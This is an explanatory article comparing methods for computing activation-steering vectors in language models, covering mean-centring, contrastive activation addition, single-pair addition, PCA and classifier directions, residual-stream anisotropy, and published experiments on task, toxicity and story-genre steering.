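# Mean-centred activation steering compared with raw and contrastive steering vectors

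## What is a steering vector, and how is one computed from example texts?

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while the model generates text. This pushes the text towards a chosen property, such as a warmer tone, a refusal or a fantasy setting. The technique, called activation steering, leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike fine-tuning, and needs no instruction in the prompt. It requires access to the model's internals, so researchers have studied it mostly on open models of modest size, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2.

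To compute a steering vector, researchers run the model on example texts that show the property, record the activations and reduce them to one vector. Several methods for this last step appeared in 2023, and they differ mainly in what, if anything, they subtract.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector whose length depends on the model (1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design used in GPT-style models, each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information between token positions, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

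Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, describe the layers as a series of additions. Each layer reads the current vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back:

new vector = old vector + output of the layer

The residual stream is a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the value of that vector for one token at one layer, so a passage of 100 tokens in a model of 32 layers gives 3,200 activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The generation procedure picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

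Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which proposes that many concepts people can name correspond to directions in the residual stream. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) infer from this that adding the right vector for a concept should move any activation towards that concept. Finding this vector is hard because nobody knows in advance how a model represents "fantasy" or "honesty".

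### The steering operation

Once a researcher has a vector v, steering replaces an activation h with

h + αv

where α is the coefficient, a single number that sets the strength of the push. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering software EasySteer, give the same formula: a positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. With α = 0 the model runs as usual. All layers above the point of addition compute from the changed vector, and attention carries the change on to later tokens.

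The formula leaves open at which layer and at which token positions to add the vector, and practice varies.

- Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, add it at the input of one layer, at a chosen stretch of the user's prompt.
- Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, add it at one layer and at every token position after the user's prompt.
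- Jorgensen and colleagues add it at one layer and only at the final token position.

A researcher can read activations at one position to build the vector and inject the vector at another. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses separate symbols for the extraction and injection positions, although in its main experiment both are the position just before the answer. Panickssery and colleagues, by contrast, read activations at the letter of a multiple-choice answer and then steer whole paragraphs of free text.

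### Recipes that average activations

The methods can be compared using three sets of activations, all recorded at the same layer. T comes from the target texts, D from a broad dataset, and B from texts that a researcher chose because they lack or oppose the target property. The notation mean(T) stands for the average of the vectors in T, and likewise for D and B. If the aim is to make a model's stories more fantastical, as in one of Jorgensen and colleagues' tasks, T holds activations from a collection of fantasy stories.

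**Raw average.**

v = mean(T)

This is the average activation on fantasy stories, with nothing subtracted. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that Todd and colleagues had earlier used the same calculation as the baseline method in their work on "function vectors", which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. The baseline was the average activation over prompts that demonstrate the task.

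**Mean-centred vector.**

v = mean(T) − mean(D)

A mean-centred steering vector is the difference between a model's typical activation on a target dataset, such as fantasy stories, and its typical activation on text in general. Jorgensen and colleagues introduced this steering method in December 2023. They average the model's activations on the target dataset, then subtract its average activation on a sample of training data. The subtraction is meant to remove the offset, a large component that nearly all activations at a layer share.

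**Contrastive vector.**

v = mean(T) − mean(B)

A contrastive steering vector captures how activations on texts with a property differ from activations on texts without it. The best-known version is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues also published in December 2023. (The conference record lists the same first author as Rimsky, so later work often cites CAA as "Rimsky et al., 2024".) Their texts are multiple-choice questions with an answer letter at the end. In one question, the model's developers would like it to speak in more slang, and the choices are (A) consent and (B) refusal. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the text ending in "A" goes into set T and the same text ending in "B" goes into set B. For each question, Panickssery and colleagues record the activation at the answer letter in both texts and subtract the activation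 for the text in set B from the one for the text in set T. They then average these differences over hundreds of questions.

**Single-pair activation addition.**

v = h("Love") − h("Hate")

Activation addition, or ActAdd, which Turner and colleagues introduced in August 2023, computes a steering vector from the difference between the activations on two short prompts. The algorithm pads the prompts to the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, records the activations at the input of a chosen layer and subtracts one set from the other, position by position. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it to the activations of the user's prompt. Prompts several tokens long therefore give a sequence of vectors, one for each position.

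Turner and colleagues define the minus prompt as an opposite, and they count both hate and indifference as opposites of love. But one of their vectors for the topic of weddings comes from "weddings" minus a blank space, which is not an opposite. Panickssery and colleagues present CAA as a way to address the noise in a vector computed from one pair, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise describes it as a refinement of activation addition that uses more data.

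### Why the pairing does not change the average

CAA averages paired differences, while the formula for the contrastive vector subtracts one average from another. The two calculations give exactly the same vector. With N pairs, in which hᵢ⁺ is the activation on the i-th target text and hᵢ⁻ the activation on its partner,

(1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = (1/N) Σ hᵢ⁺ − (1/N) Σ hᵢ⁻ = mean(T) − mean(B)

However the activations are paired, the average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two means, because the order of additions and subtractions doesn't change a sum. Suppose the target activations are (5, 1) and (7, 3), and the baseline activations are (4, 1) and (6, 1). Pairing them in that order gives the differences (1, 0) and (1, 2), which average to (1, 1). Swapping the partners gives (−1, 0) and (3, 2), which also average to (1, 1). Subtracting the baseline mean, (5, 1), from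 the target mean, (6, 2), gives (1, 1) as well.

Both the paired and unpaired forms remain in use. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* writes the CAA vector as an average over pairs. *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit for experiments on model internals, computes the mean activation for a group of true statements minus the mean for a group of false ones, without pairing them.

Pairing matters when a researcher collects the texts. If every question occurs once in T and once in B, whatever the question contributes regardless of its answer is the same in both averages and cancels. Panickssery and colleagues give this reason for changing only the answer letter. This cancellation isn't guaranteed when the two sets of texts come from different sources. If the fantasy stories come from long novels and the baseline texts from short news items, the vector will contain some of the difference between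 novels and news.

However, pairing cancels only what the two texts in a pair share. In the CAA format, the two texts always have different answer letters, and Panickssery and colleagues find that activations on "A" and "B" form separate clusters regardless of the behaviour. If the target answer were "A" in every question, the vector would combine the behaviour with the letter. The target answer therefore has to be "A" in about half of the questions and "B" in the rest to cancel the effect of the letter.

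### Directions from PCA and from classifiers

Two other methods replace the subtraction of means with a standard statistical tool. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) presents them in the same notation as CAA, which shows that all three can start from the same recorded activations.

**PCA direction.**

v = TopPC(h₁⁺ − h₁⁻, h₂⁺ − h₂⁻, …)

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and TopPC stands for that direction. Zou, Phan and colleagues published this method in *Representation Engineering* (October 2023) as linear artificial tomography. They place each text in a template that names the concept, with wording such as "Consider the amount of fantasy in the following", and end the template with "The amount of fantasy is". They record the activation at the last token, just before the model would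 generate the amount. They sort the texts into pairs, typically 5 to 128 of them, subtract within each pair, scale the differences to a common length and take the first principal component.

The pairs can be random, so the recipe needs hardly any labels. It still needs some to choose between v and −v, because both fit the data equally well as directions of greatest variance, but one would make stories less fantastical. Zou and colleagues use labelled examples to make this choice. Unlike the average, the PCA direction also depends on how the examples are paired. In the small example above, the differences (1, 0) and (1, 2) vary only in their second number, while the differences after the swap, (−1, 0) and (3, 2), vary mostly in their first.

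**Classifier direction.**

v = θ, where sigmoid(θ · h) estimates the probability that h belongs to T

A linear classifier scores each activation by multiplying its numbers by weights θ and adding the products. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts θ to separate T from B as well as possible. The trained θ is used as the steering vector because moving an activation along θ raises its score fastest. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) lists supervised classifiers like this one and unsupervised PCA as the two usual ways to extract a direction.

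In June 2023, Li and colleagues used classifier directions to make models answer more truthfully. They worked on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, instead of the residual stream. They trained a classifier for each head on correct and incorrect answers to questions, kept the heads with the most accurate classifiers and shifted the output of those heads during generation. They also compared the classifier direction with the difference of means, the vector from the mean of the false answers to the mean of the true ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (October 2023) proposes the difference of means as a simple, optimisation-free alternative to a trained classifier.

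The recipes also produce vectors of different lengths. The length of a difference of means is the distance between the two means. In Im and Li's formulation, the PCA direction has length 1, and the classifier direction has a length equal to the standard deviation of the activations along it. The same coefficient can therefore produce a small shift with one recipe and a large one with another.

### What to subtract when there is no opposite

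For the fantasy example, the recipes call for quite different material.

| Recipe | Data for making stories more fantastical | Is an opposite necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | Fantasy stories | No |
| Mean-centred vector | Fantasy stories and a broad sample of text | No |
| Contrastive vector | Fantasy stories and stories without fantasy, ideally with the same openings | Yes |
| Single-pair activation addition | Two short prompts, such as "magic" and "everyday life" | Usually, though a blank prompt can stand in |
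| PCA direction | Pairs of stories in a template that names the concept, and a few labels for the sign | No, but the concept needs a name |
| Classifier direction | Stories with the label "fantasy" or "not fantasy" | Yes, as negative examples |

A genre such as fantasy has no obvious opposite to use as a baseline, unlike love and hate or two answers to the same question. The baseline texts could be realist fiction, science fiction or newspaper reports. Each choice gives a different vector, because the subtraction keeps everything that separates the two sets of texts. A fantasy vector computed against science fiction would lose much of what the two genres share, such as invented worlds, while one computed against newspaper reports would keep features of storytelling in general.

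Jorgensen and colleagues developed mean-centring for cases like this one, where someone has a dataset that shows a behaviour but can't describe the behaviour briefly enough for a template or name its opposite. That person must decide whether to subtract nothing, the average activation for ordinary text, or the activation for the closest opposite they can write down.

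## Why does a raw average of target activations steer poorly?

In many models, a raw average of activations on fantasy stories contains little that is specific to fantasy. Averaging cancels much of what differs from token to token but keeps the offset that all activations share, so adding a raw average mostly adds more of that offset.

### Anisotropy and the size of the offset

Anisotropy is the tendency of activations to point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly around zero. Researchers usually measure it with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

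cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. If a model's activations were spread evenly across all directions, the average cosine over random pairs would be close to 0.

Jorgensen and colleagues measured this average in eight models. For the four sizes of GPT-2, they compared activations from 44 short strings of training text, and for the larger models they used the first 100 tokens of 50 web texts. Every GPT-2 model had an offset at every layer of the residual stream, though in the two largest it started small and grew over the first few layers. GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B also showed substantial anisotropy. Anisotropy was much lower in Llama 2 7B and 13B, but still above zero.

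Large offsets persist in models newer than Llama 2. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) sampled 5,000 pairs of token activations per layer from text in ten languages. At the layer where a model's languages overlapped most, the average cosine similarity within a pair was 0.99 in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, both released in 2025, and 0.95 in the older BLOOM-7.1B. They report values above 0.85 at mid-depth in all 21 base models, although they also note a dip to 0.57 inside XGLM-4.5B. In most model families, the similarity fell sharply in the last two layers.

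A simple model translates these values into lengths. Suppose each activation is the offset b plus a remainder r of fixed length, and the remainders are perpendicular to b and, on average, to each other. The average cosine is then

|b|² / (|b|² + |r|²)

A value of 0.5 means the offset is as long as the rest of the activation. At 0.9 it is three times as long, and at 0.99 ten times.

Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, also measured the offset directly, dividing the length of the mean activation by the average length of the activations. The ratio ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across the layers of CodeLlama-7B and from 0.92 to 0.97 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The CodeLlama ratios are surprisingly high given the low anisotropy of Llama 2, from which Meta built the model, but Diera and colleagues first averaged the activations within each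 program, which removes differences between tokens and makes the remaining vectors more alike. A raw steering vector is also an average of activations, so the offset may dominate it even in a model whose individual activations point in fairly different directions.

For steering, average cosine is more informative than IsoScore because it is sensitive to the activations' shared offset from zero. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) describes IsoScore, an alternative measure based on the covariance of the vectors, and relays the objection to average cosine that isotropy, strictly defined, concerns how evenly the variance spreads over the dimensions. But covariance ignores the mean, so a perfectly round cloud of activations far from zero would get a perfect IsoScore despite its large offset.

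### What the average contains

Jorgensen and colleagues describe each activation on a target text as a sum of three parts:

hᵢ = sᵢf + b + nᵢ

Here f is the direction that represents the target behaviour, such as fantasy, and sᵢ is its strength in the i-th activation. The offset b is the same in all activations at the layer. The noise nᵢ covers whatever else the activation encodes, such as the current word or the name of a character. Averaging N such activations gives

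mean(T) = s̄f + b + (1/N) Σ nᵢ

where s̄ is the average strength. If the noise vectors are independent and have a mean of zero, the law of large numbers applies: their average shrinks towards zero as N grows. The raw average then approaches s̄f + b. More data cannot remove b, because b is identical in every term of the sum.

In mean-centring, mean(D) serves as the estimate of b:

mean(T) − mean(D) ≈ (s̄f + b) − b = s̄f

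The result depends on several assumptions, which fail in different ways.

- **The noise has a mean of zero.** This fails when the target texts share something besides the target property. Jorgensen and colleagues obtained their 200 fantasy stories by sending GPT-3.5 the same request for a story of at most ten lines, and two of the three samples they print open with "In a realm where dreams". The habits of GPT-3.5 as a storyteller therefore end up in the vector along with fantasy, and another thousand stories from the same request would not remove them.
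- **The noise vectors are independent.** Tokens from one story share characters and a setting, so 200 stories of 100 tokens hold far less information than 20,000 unrelated activations. This makes the average less precise but does not bias it.
- **The broad mean approximates b.** If ordinary text contains a little fantasy, the subtraction removes some of f, which shortens the vector without turning it. A broad sample with a character of its own does more damage. For GPT-2, Jorgensen and colleagues used 200 web documents of under 500 tokens each, so the centred vector may also point away from the style of short web pages.
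- **One offset fits all activations.** Jorgensen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that activations form distinct clusters, and a single mean can fall between clusters. Even without clusters, a few directions may dominate what is left after centring. In Qwen3-8B, Holmström and colleagues found a layer where two directions held 98% of the variance around the mean.

### A worked example

Suppose the offset b has length 10. Two concepts, fantasy (f₁) and sport (f₂), each have length 1 and are perpendicular to b and to each other. With a strength of 1 and no remaining noise, the raw averages are b + f₁ and b + f₂, and each has length √101, or about 10.05. Their cosines are

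cos(b + f₁, b + f₂) = 100 / 101 ≈ 0.99

cos(b + f₁, f₁) = 1 / √101 ≈ 0.10

The raw vectors for fantasy and sport are almost identical, and each is nearly perpendicular to its own concept direction. Centring turns them into f₁ and f₂, which have a cosine similarity of 0 with each other and 1 with their own concept directions.

Now take a model whose current activation is exactly b, with no fantasy in it, and steer it with coefficient α. The raw average gives

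b + α(b + f₁) = (1 + α)b + αf₁

and the centred vector gives

b + αf₁

Adding the raw vector increases both the concept and the offset. The ratio of concept length to offset length is α / (10(1 + α)) with the raw vector and α / 10 with the centred vector.

| Coefficient α | Concept-to-offset ratio, raw average | Concept-to-offset ratio, centred vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 1.0 |
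| 100 | 0.099 | 10 |

With the raw average, the ratio stays below 0.1 for every positive coefficient, where 0.1 is the ratio in the average fantasy text itself, b + f₁. A raw average can therefore turn an activation towards a typical fantasy activation, which may have some effect, but unlike the centred vector, it cannot push the activation beyond that limit.

The ceiling depends on the size of the offset. If the offset had length 1, the ceiling would be 1.0 and a raw average would work much better. This suggests that centring would matter most in strongly anisotropic models, but Jorgensen and colleagues found no such pattern across a model's layers.

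### Why the ratio matters more than the amount

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains that each attention and feed-forward module in a transformer receives a normalised copy of the activation, and that the model normalises once more before it computes the scores for the next token. Normalisation rescales the vector to a roughly standard length, so only its direction matters much. A raw average with a coefficient of 100 adds 100 units of fantasy, but these come with 1,010 units of offset, so fantasy makes up about a tenth of the vector's length after rescaling. With the centred vector and α = 10, fantasy and offset are equally long, and the steered activation has a cosine of 0.71 with fantasy.

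Adding the raw average also makes the prompt's contribution to the activation relatively smaller. Suppose the activation contains the offset, with length 10, and a component of length 5 for what the user wrote, so the ratio of the component to the offset is 0.5. Adding the raw average with α = 10 raises the offset to 110 and cuts this ratio to 0.045. Adding the centred vector leaves the ratio at 0.5, although a large enough coefficient would still make the prompt's component small relative to the added vector.

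Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the steering coefficient grows, the next-token scores converge to those that the model's output layer would compute from the normalised steering vector alone, whatever the prompt. In their experiments with difference-of-means vectors, a coefficient of 200 produced likely next tokens such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, or "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine. Their proof implies that strong steering with a raw average would produce tokens that mostly reflect the offset and are therefore much the same for every concept.

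Normalisation may sound as if it already solves the problem, since LayerNorm, one common form, also subtracts a mean. It is a different mean. LayerNorm takes one activation, averages its coordinates and subtracts that single number from each of them. Mean-centring takes one coordinate at a time, averages it over many activations and subtracts the resulting vector. Consider two activations with a large shared first coordinate, (12, 1, 2) and (12, 3, 0):

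| | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (12, 1, 2) | (12, 3, 0) |
| Minus the mean of its own coordinates, 5 | (7, −4, −3) | (7, −2, −5) |
| Minus the mean of the two activations, (12, 2, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 1, −1) |

After LayerNorm's subtraction, both vectors have the same large first coordinate, and their cosine falls only from 0.97 to 0.95. Only subtracting the mean over activations removes the shared part. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, and RMSNorm subtracts nothing.

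### Reading the vectors as words

The logit lens reveals the offset's dominance by converting a steering vector into words. It takes the dot product of the steering vector with each vocabulary token's output vector and ranks the tokens by the result. Jorgensen and colleagues applied it to vectors from fantasy, science fiction and sports stories at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers.

| Genre | Top words, raw average | Top words, mean-centred vector |
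|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | enchanted, mystical, magical, awakened |
| Science fiction | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | humankind, humanity, mankind, interstellar |
| Sports | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | victorious, triumph, cheering, triumphant |

The first author had reported the same test four months earlier in a LessWrong post, *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023). The post lists eight words per genre, and the raw averages share the first seven. In the first few layers, however, the raw averages gave different words for different genres, which fits the small offset that both publications found at the start of GPT-2 XL.

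The centred words differ between the two publications. The post gives "Elven", "warrior" and "jewel" for fantasy at layer 29, while the paper lists those words under layer 1, so at least one layer label must be wrong. Both lists still clearly belong to the genre. The evidence covers one model and three genres, and a word list does not show how the model will write when steered, although it corresponds closely to the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for very large coefficients.

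The sports vector also shows noise that does not average out. In the post, its top words after centring include "swirling", "clenched", "pounding" and "longing", which suggest dramatic storytelling more than sport. When ojorgensen subtracted the mean over stories of several genres instead of the general mean, the top words became "applause", "clinch", "cheering" and "spectators".

### Why do models have an offset?

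Mean-centring works the same way whatever causes the offset, and researchers have not settled on a cause. The oldest explanation is that the loss function keeps pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens in a consistent direction during training, so the whole set of vectors drifts away from zero. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk traced the shift more specifically to Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a model's weights. Both explanations concern the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input and output, and they explain less about the layers in between. In GPT-2 XL, most of the offset appears only after the first layer.

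Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether rare tokens could be the only cause of anisotropy. They measured models that read characters or bytes, which have no rare word fragments, as well as speech and image models. Nearly all the transformers were anisotropic in at least some layers, while most of the convolutional image models were not. They then added a common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer and found that attention concentrated more sharply on a few tokens. They propose that training favours such sharp attention and that the common vector helps produce it.

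In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the mean offset in Qwen3-0.6B's activations grew relative to the rest of the activations during training. Attention and the feed-forward networks both amplified it early on, but later, mainly the feed-forward networks did.

The offset may also be useful to the model. ojorgensen guesses that it preserves the strength of a feature through normalisation. Without an offset, 0.5f and 5f point in the same direction, so normalisation makes them identical. With an offset b of length 10, they become b + 0.5f and b + 5f, whose concept-to-offset ratios are 0.05 and 0.5, so they still differ after normalisation. Nobody has tested this guess directly. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) likewise argues that anisotropy may help a model to generalise and need not be a defect.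 In the comparison by Holmström and colleagues, the two most anisotropic families were also the best at transferring skills between languages, though this correlation doesn't show that anisotropy helped.

### The precedent in word embeddings

Jorgensen and colleagues took the idea of subtracting the mean from research on word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the vectors in word2vec, GloVe and similar collections have a nonzero mean, whose length is about one-sixth to one-half of the vectors' average length. They subtracted this mean and then removed the few directions with the most variance (three of 300 for word2vec and two for GloVe). Scores rose by 4% on average across 21 datasets that test whether similar sentences get similar vectors. Because they applied both steps together, these results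 don't isolate the effect of subtracting the mean, which is the only step that mean-centred steering keeps.

The gain was just 0.4% on word analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". Mu and Viswanath suggest that solving an analogy already subtracts one word vector from another, which cancels part of what the vectors share. A contrastive steering vector cancels the offset in the same way.

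*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025), which studies embeddings for whole texts, reports early observations that subtracting the mean vector helps more in models where that vector is longer. The selection of the study's 38 models favoured those with long means, so they are not a neutral sample. Full whitening, which subtracts the mean and also equalises the variance in every direction, made every model tested worse.

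## How much did subtracting the dataset mean improve on the raw average?

In the clearest test, subtracting the dataset mean raised a model's accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%. Jorgensen and colleagues ran this test in December 2023 on GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, which they steered to do simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They also used mean-centred vectors to make GPT-2 Small write less toxic comments and to change the genre of its stories. Centring also did better than the raw average in the toxicity test, but that test had a weaker design. The genre test did not include a raw average.

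### Steering a model to carry out a task

A function vector makes a model carry out a task without an instruction or examples in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, computed these vectors from prompts that demonstrate a task through examples. A short prompt for antonyms would be "hot:cold, old:". The model must infer the task from the examples to answer, so its activation at the final colon should contain information about the task.

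The baseline adds the raw average of the activations at the final colon while the model processes a new word with no examples, such as "simple:". For antonyms, this produced the right answer 24.3% of the time at layer 12 of GPT-J.

Jorgensen and colleagues kept this set-up but subtracted the model's mean activation on ordinary training text from the average. They tested it on six tasks, which were giving a word's antonym, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating English into French, putting a verb into the past tense and making a noun plural. At layer 15, average accuracy rose by 16.5 percentage points. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating into French, and the other four tasks improved only slightly.

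This is the paper's best evidence for centring, because the two vectors differ only in the subtraction and each answer is either right or wrong. But it covers one model, and centring did not help at every layer. The percentages also leave out the hardest words, because Jorgensen and colleagues used the evaluation from Todd and colleagues, which tests only words that the model gets right after seeing ten examples. A score of 45.7% therefore means that, with the vector, GPT-J got right a little under half of the words it could already get right with examples.

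### The stronger method that centring did not beat

Todd and colleagues used the raw average only as a starting point. In GPT-J, their own function vector uses ten selected attention heads out of 448 instead of the whole residual stream.

1. For each head and each task, average the head's output at the last token over the prompts that demonstrate the task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts so that the pairs no longer reveal the task, and run the model on these prompts.
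3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Repeat this for every head.
4. Average the rise over all tasks and prompts, and keep the ten heads with the largest averages.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of these ten heads. The sum is the function vector.

Todd and colleagues compared the two vectors at layer 9 of GPT-J, averaging over the same six tasks. They added each vector to prompts that contained only the new word and to prompts with shuffled examples.

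| Vector added | Accuracy, new word only | Accuracy, shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| Raw average | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| Function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |

The raw average barely improved accuracy when the prompt was a single word, but doubled it when the prompt contained shuffled examples. These examples pair each word with the wrong answer, but they still show the model the format and the kind of answer to give, so the vector has less information to add. A raw average can therefore be useful, despite its large offset, when the prompt already conveys part of the task.

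Centring brought the average closer to the function vector, but the centred average still scored lower, at 45.7% at layer 15 compared with 57.5% at layer 9. The choice of layer matters a great deal here, since the raw average scored 9.5% in one study and 29.2% in the other. Jorgensen and colleagues' claim of a significant improvement over previous baselines holds for the raw average but not for the method that Todd and colleagues recommend. However, centring takes much less computation, because it needs one extra average, while selecting heads requires a separate run for every head on every shuffled prompt.

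Later studies disagree about how reliable function vectors are. *Steering off Course* (2025) reports that, with default settings, they matched the accuracy of a five-example prompt in only 20% of model and task combinations. Searching over the number of heads and the coefficient raised this to 52%. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports better results on 12 tasks in six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. With the best layer and coefficient, function vectors raised accuracy over a prompt with no examples by an average of 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. Steered accuracy tended to be highest on the tasks the model did best without steering, which suggests that function vectors activate abilities the model already has rather than add new ones.

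### A replication with tuned vectors

Jorgensen and colleagues do not report a search over coefficients for the comparison at layer 15, so the raw average might have done better with a different coefficient or at a different layer. Postmus and Abreu (2024) largely removed this doubt in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*. They repeated the experiment on GPT-J, tried both vectors at every layer with eight coefficients from 0.5 to 5, and reported the best result for each.

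They also tested conceptors, which replace the addition of a vector with a multiplication:

h′ = βCh

The matrix C keeps the parts of an activation h that lie along directions in which the target activations are large, and shrinks the rest. The number β rescales the result.

| Task | Raw average | Mean-centred vector | Conceptor | Mean-centred conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
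| Capitalising | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Present to past | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |

Centring improved the steering vector on all five tasks and raised the mean score from 46.9% to 61.5%. This gain of 14.7 points is close to the 16.5 points that Jorgensen and colleagues found, so it does not depend on a poorly tuned raw average. The gains were again largest for capitals and French. Capitalising had little room to improve because the raw average already scored above 93%.

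Tuning mattered about as much as centring, though. It brought the raw average to 46.9%, close to the result for Jorgensen and colleagues' centred vector, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of tasks.

The replication is independent but narrow. Postmus and Abreu used the same model, the same tasks apart from plurals, and the same 200 web texts for the mean, so any peculiarity of GPT-J or of those texts would affect both studies. They also ran GPT-NeoX-20B, but report the effect of centring only for GPT-J. They chose the best settings from the same results they report, which inflates the absolute scores of all four methods.

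Even without centring, conceptors beat the mean-centred vector on every task, and centring changed their scores by less than four points. One likely reason for the small change is that multiplying an activation by a conceptor does not add extra offset, so centring has less to correct. However, a conceptor is a matrix, which takes more memory than a vector (67 MB when activations have 4,096 numbers).

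Todd and colleagues report function-vector scores for GPT-J that range from 19.7% for the past tense to 83.2% for capitals. The centred vector scored 83.3% on the past tense and 63.9% on capitals, but with the best layer and coefficient for each task. Neither study compares the two methods with the same tuning, so these scores don't show whether a centred average can match a function vector.

### Making toxic comments less toxic

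One-word answers reveal little about tone or style, and a vector that works for tasks may fail to change either. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) compares function vectors with in-context vectors, which researchers also compute from demonstrations. Function vectors did better on tasks with a definite answer but worse on both tests of behaviour. When the aim was to change the sentiment of a text, they pushed it the wrong way.

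Jorgensen and colleagues tested tone by giving GPT-2 Small the first halves of 95 toxic internet comments and letting it continue them. They compared five conditions:

- **Centred loving vector:** the mean activation on 500 short loving texts from GPT-3.5, minus the dataset mean.
- **Raw loving average:** the mean activation on the same 500 texts, with nothing subtracted.
- **Centred non-toxic vector:** the mean activation on comments with a score of zero for toxicity, insults, threats and similar categories, minus the dataset mean.
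- **Activation addition:** the activations on "Love" minus those on "Hate".
- **No steering.**

One classifier scored the continuations for positive sentiment and another for toxicity. The centred loving vector produced the most positive and least toxic text of the five conditions, and it clearly outperformed the raw average of the same texts. The centred non-toxic vector reduced toxicity without raising sentiment much, which suggests that the target texts can control fairly specific aspects of the output. Jorgensen and colleagues present these results as graphs and do not state the average scores.

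The toxicity test is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose each coefficient to minimise the same score they reported. The sentiment score is a fairer check because it was not used to choose the coefficients. But neither classifier penalises text that makes no sense, so a method can outscore the others by steering so strongly that the model stops responding to the comment and repeats pleasant phrases.

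The sample continuations suggest that centred steering made the text less coherent. With the centred loving vector, GPT-2 Small answered one insult with repeated declarations of love, and another continuation contains "forever, forever, forever". The unsteered samples are often unpleasant, but most are easier to follow. Jorgensen and colleagues write that their method maintains coherence, but they did not measure fluency in this test. Activation addition produced even more broken sentences, so the loss of coherence was not specific to centring.

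It is also unclear how well they tuned the coefficient for the raw average. They list a single coefficient of 65 for "loving" steering and do not state whether the raw average had its own. A raw average is usually much longer than a centred vector because it includes the offset, so a coefficient that suits the centred vector can be far too large for the raw average. The result is consistent with the function-vector experiments, but it would be weak evidence without them.

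The comparison with activation addition supports an even weaker conclusion, because it set a vector from 500 texts against a vector from one pair of words. The centred vector may have done better because it used more data. A fair test would have subtracted the mean activation on 500 hateful texts from the mean on the 500 loving ones. The experiment does show that someone with a collection of examples and no opposite set can do at least as well on these two scores as someone using a simple word pair.

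### Changing the genre of a story

Mean-centring should be most useful for properties with no obvious opposite, such as literary genres. Jorgensen and colleagues took fantasy, science fiction and sports stories written by GPT-3.5, cut them in half and had a steered GPT-2 Small continue each one for 80 tokens. They steered fantasy stories towards science fiction, science fiction stories towards sports and sports stories towards fantasy.

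The scoring used a list of word stems for each genre. A stem counted as a fantasy word, for example, if it appeared at least twice in the fantasy stories and never in the other two collections. In all three experiments, steering made words from the target genre more frequent and words from the original genre less frequent.

The experiment compared the centred vector only with the unsteered model, so it shows that a centred vector can change the vocabulary of a story, but not that centring was necessary. The raw averages had looked useless when Jorgensen and colleagues converted them into words, but nobody tested whether they could change the stories.

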